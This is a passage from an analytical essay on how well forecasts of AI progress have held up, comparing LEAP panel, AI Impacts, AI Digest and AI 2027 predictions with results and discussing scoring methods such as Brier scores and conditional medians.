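The panel has since come to expect more from AI. In the first survey and again nine months later, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had underestimated AI most in 2022 and still gave lower impact ratings than the experts, but they expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

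### How LEAP's results change in the retelling

In one LEAP question, experts forecast whether more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree and, if it did, a median year of 2050 for that agreement.

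The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. An 80% chance of agreement and a 50% chance that, if there is agreement, it comes by 2050 make a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so interpolation puts the unconditional median at around 2057. The same answers therefore give a median about seven years later once the condition is accounted for.

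The institute has corrected a similar slip before, when readers objected to its reporting the panel's expected vote shares for three scenarios as probabilities. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the blog post on the panel's fifth survey gives a very different account from the full report. Anyone who wants to score LEAP should work from its question texts.

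### Forecasts of a major mathematical result

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which is the clearest case of an event that experts expected far too late. Several groups had made forecasts about it or something close to it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 27 years away, or about 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
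| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The first two rows come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 figure, as well as a forecast of 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Todd reports the second figure, which is based on responses from over 1,000 researchers.

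Between the two surveys, the expected date moved about four years later, even though AI had improved. This shift may mean little. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must use judgement both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. The group of respondents also changes from one survey to the next.

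Whether an event in 2026 makes a median forecast of 2054 a terrible miss depends on how much probability the researchers placed on the first two years. If they gave the event the same chance each year until it happened, a median 29 years away implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Under the same assumption, the LEAP experts' 60% by 2040 implies about 6%.

LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy, because *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81% by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. If the result stands, the median forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though hardly anyone expected the answer within 13 months. A distant deadline can reward forecasters who are badly wrong about timing. Nearer deadlines, which LEAP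 also asked about, are a better test. For example, Todd's 7% for December 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.86.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct prediction of a surprising event is weak evidence of skill, because almost any outcome usually has someone predicting it.

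### A survey that was nearly right

Some forecasters predicted AI progress well over the same period. At the end of 2024, the education project AI Digest opened a survey on what AI would do in 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

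| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
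| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score was already above the median of the forecasts made before the announcement. Those early forecasters expected less progress in a year than AI made in weeks, and later forecasts brought the overall median closer to the actual result. A platform should therefore publish the date of each forecast, or at least separate medians for forecasts made before and after a big release.

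The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With December revenue, it would have been about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result, so the outdated baseline explains only a small part of the error.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each question. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

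OpenAI's criteria for the higher level in the weapons forecast allowed either of two conditions: helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or giving someone with basic training meaningful help to create a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first was too hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the forecast was wrong because meeting the second was enough. A forecaster who estimated the two conditions separately would have been less likely to overlook the second.

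People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show who was right about the bigger question.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Because the scenario includes dated figures, its writers can compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

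The overall score for a set of forecasts can depend on how they are averaged. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It grouped the predictions by subject and gave each subject equal weight. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders preferred the lower figure because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power it uses.

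Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario. The project's published graph contained an error, so anyone who took the forecast from it would have found growth at only 66% of the predicted pace and graded the forecast as a failure.

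In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be due to the project dropping its older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The project announced the change, but the February and August figures are not strictly comparable. If it had also published the August result for the old list, readers could have seen how much the pace had changed.

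The project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025, partly because a METR study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The lower starting point made progress look further behind the scenario's schedule. One of the graders told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The scenario's largest error was on public attention to AI, where the survey the project had chosen showed no increase. The project wonders whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year ago. That may well be true, but the same reasoning can lead people to change a measure after a bad result. Keeping the old survey and adding a second measure would avoid this problem.

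In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives computing power a high priority in mid-2026. The project judges that this has not happened, and no average would show this difference.

A pace is easy to understand but isn't a proper score, because the scenario didn't give probabilities for each event. Its writers presented it as one especially likely course of events, and some of them privately expected things to take longer. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median date of 2030 for an AI that codes better than any human, while the scenario had it in 2027. The project calculates that AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

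### One hit in five

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026, apart from company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. But on 15 August, the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, reported that only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. The correct one was about AI winning Olympiad gold. The four incorrect ones were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

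Both scorecards can be right, because they cover different claims. The ledger's stated scope is "the loudest public predictions about AI", and people attract attention by promising rapid progress. Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts by panels, whose medians leave out the boldest members' views. Other scorecards fall between these two.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, October 2026 | Mostly numerical forecasts for 2025 and 2026 | Almost everyone too slow |
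| AI Forecast Ledger, August 2026 | Prominent public claims | 1 hit, 4 misses |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | Its own predictions for the following year, 2018–2025 | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |
| *Situational Awareness* scorecard, mid-2026 | The main predictions in one set of essays | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 4 undecided |

Aschenbrenner's record on the *Situational Awareness* scorecard depends heavily on how unresolved predictions are counted. The only settled prediction, that openly available models would fade, was wrong, which makes his record zero out of one. It rises to three out of four if predictions rated "on track" count as successes.

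Pass-or-fail grading also penalizes deadlines that are too early but not those that are too late. Suppose that in January 2025 a company leader says AI will do something within six months, a cautious expert says it will happen by the end of 2030, and it happens in March 2026. The leader was off by eight months and the expert by almost five years, yet under the ledger's method the leader's forecast would be a miss and the expert's a hit. Under Todd's method, the leader would be slightly optimistic and the expert much too slow. He suggests that when a company leader promises something in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

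The ledger's entry for its one hit has the opposite problem. It credits the Olympiad forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the event a probability of at least 16% in his bet with Paul Christiano. It is strange to call that a hit, since a forecaster who gives 16% would normally expect the event not to happen. At 16%, his Brier score would be 0.71.

Whether Hinton's prediction counts as a miss depends on how his words are interpreted. He said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them. Under the ledger's criterion, the prediction is met only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The evidence cited there is that the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better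 than they could in 2021, which was his claim about capability.

By 4 September, the ledger had dropped a claim about agents earning revenue, reducing its logged claims from 12 to 11. The number of claims "on track" had risen from one to three. Hinton's entry now included a projected 25.7% growth in the supply of radiologists from 2023 to 2055, but this figure is itself a forecast, so it can't show what had happened by 2021.

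### The record by kind of indicator

Sorting the forecasts by what they measured gives a more useful picture than sorting them by who made them.

| Kind | Did it resolve on time? | What people could dispute | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Yes, and several forecasts fell early | Revised scores and incomplete test sets | Mostly too low |
| Events | Often, but certification can take years | What counts and who confirms it | Panels too late, company leaders too early |
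| Economic and social data | Yes, usually after a delay | Baselines and which month counts | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Judged outcomes | One of four void, and panel votes still open | The judge's scale and the wording of results | Too low on weapons |

**Benchmarks** resolved most reliably. The 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP's questions on FrontierMath and programming provide ten median forecasts with known results. Nine were too low, two of them only slightly. The tenth, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high, and *AI 2027* also overestimated that benchmark. Forecasters had reasoned that companies were training hard for it and that scores would soon approach the maximum. Epoch AI agrees with the reasoning and is puzzled that scores did not rise further. LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon will probably also prove too low.

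The disputes about benchmarks were small. Epoch AI changed its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and its RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Neither issue changes the direction of the error, but the first could have decided a question with a 70% threshold, and the second could have decided a question that required the full test.

Events are harder to resolve because somebody has to decide that they have happened. Platforms answered questions about the Olympiad result differently even though it had a fixed date and an official cutoff. Forecasts of events also differ most between groups. Panels expected Olympiad gold and major proofs too late, while company leaders expected human-level AI too soon. That pattern could arise solely from which forecasts scorers choose, because they tend to pick panel forecasts of events that have happened and leaders'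 forecasts of events that have not.

The AI Digest forecasters, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* all underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027* had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had reached $65 billion in July. Forecasts of slow change elsewhere in the economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Someone relying only on revenue would have expected ordinary work to change much more than it has.

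Judged outcomes have the fewest results so far, though they include the questions most closely related to risk. OpenAI's risk levels are the only judged series with several results, and one of the four questions failed because the company changed its categories. LEAP's vote on the three scenarios is not due until the end of 2030, and its AGI vote could be decades away. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated AI on hacking and weapons, the two subjects most closely tied to catastrophic misuse, even though most of them were already worried about AI.

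### How little evidence there is

Together, these scorecards contain a few dozen resolved questions about AI, and many overlap. FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP, and Olympiad gold appears in both the tournament and the ledger. Nearly all the recent benchmark results come from 2023 to 2026, when models improved unusually fast. A forecaster who assumed fast progress would have done well on most of them, but the record can't show how that forecaster would do if progress slowed.

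Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results toward underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low in April but can't prove too high until December has passed. Several of the forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026 were for the end of that year or later. His early results were therefore bound to contain more underestimates than overestimates, even if the two were equally common among all the forecasts.

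The bias can't explain the AI results in the 2022 tournament or the AI Digest survey, because those forecasts had reached their deadlines. It also can't explain the FrontierMath result, because the score of 94% was so far above the forecasts that waiting until December could not have changed the verdict. The bias matters more when results are close to the forecast. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice the July figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks this is the one forecast where he may have been too optimistic, and nobody can grade it until the December figures come out.
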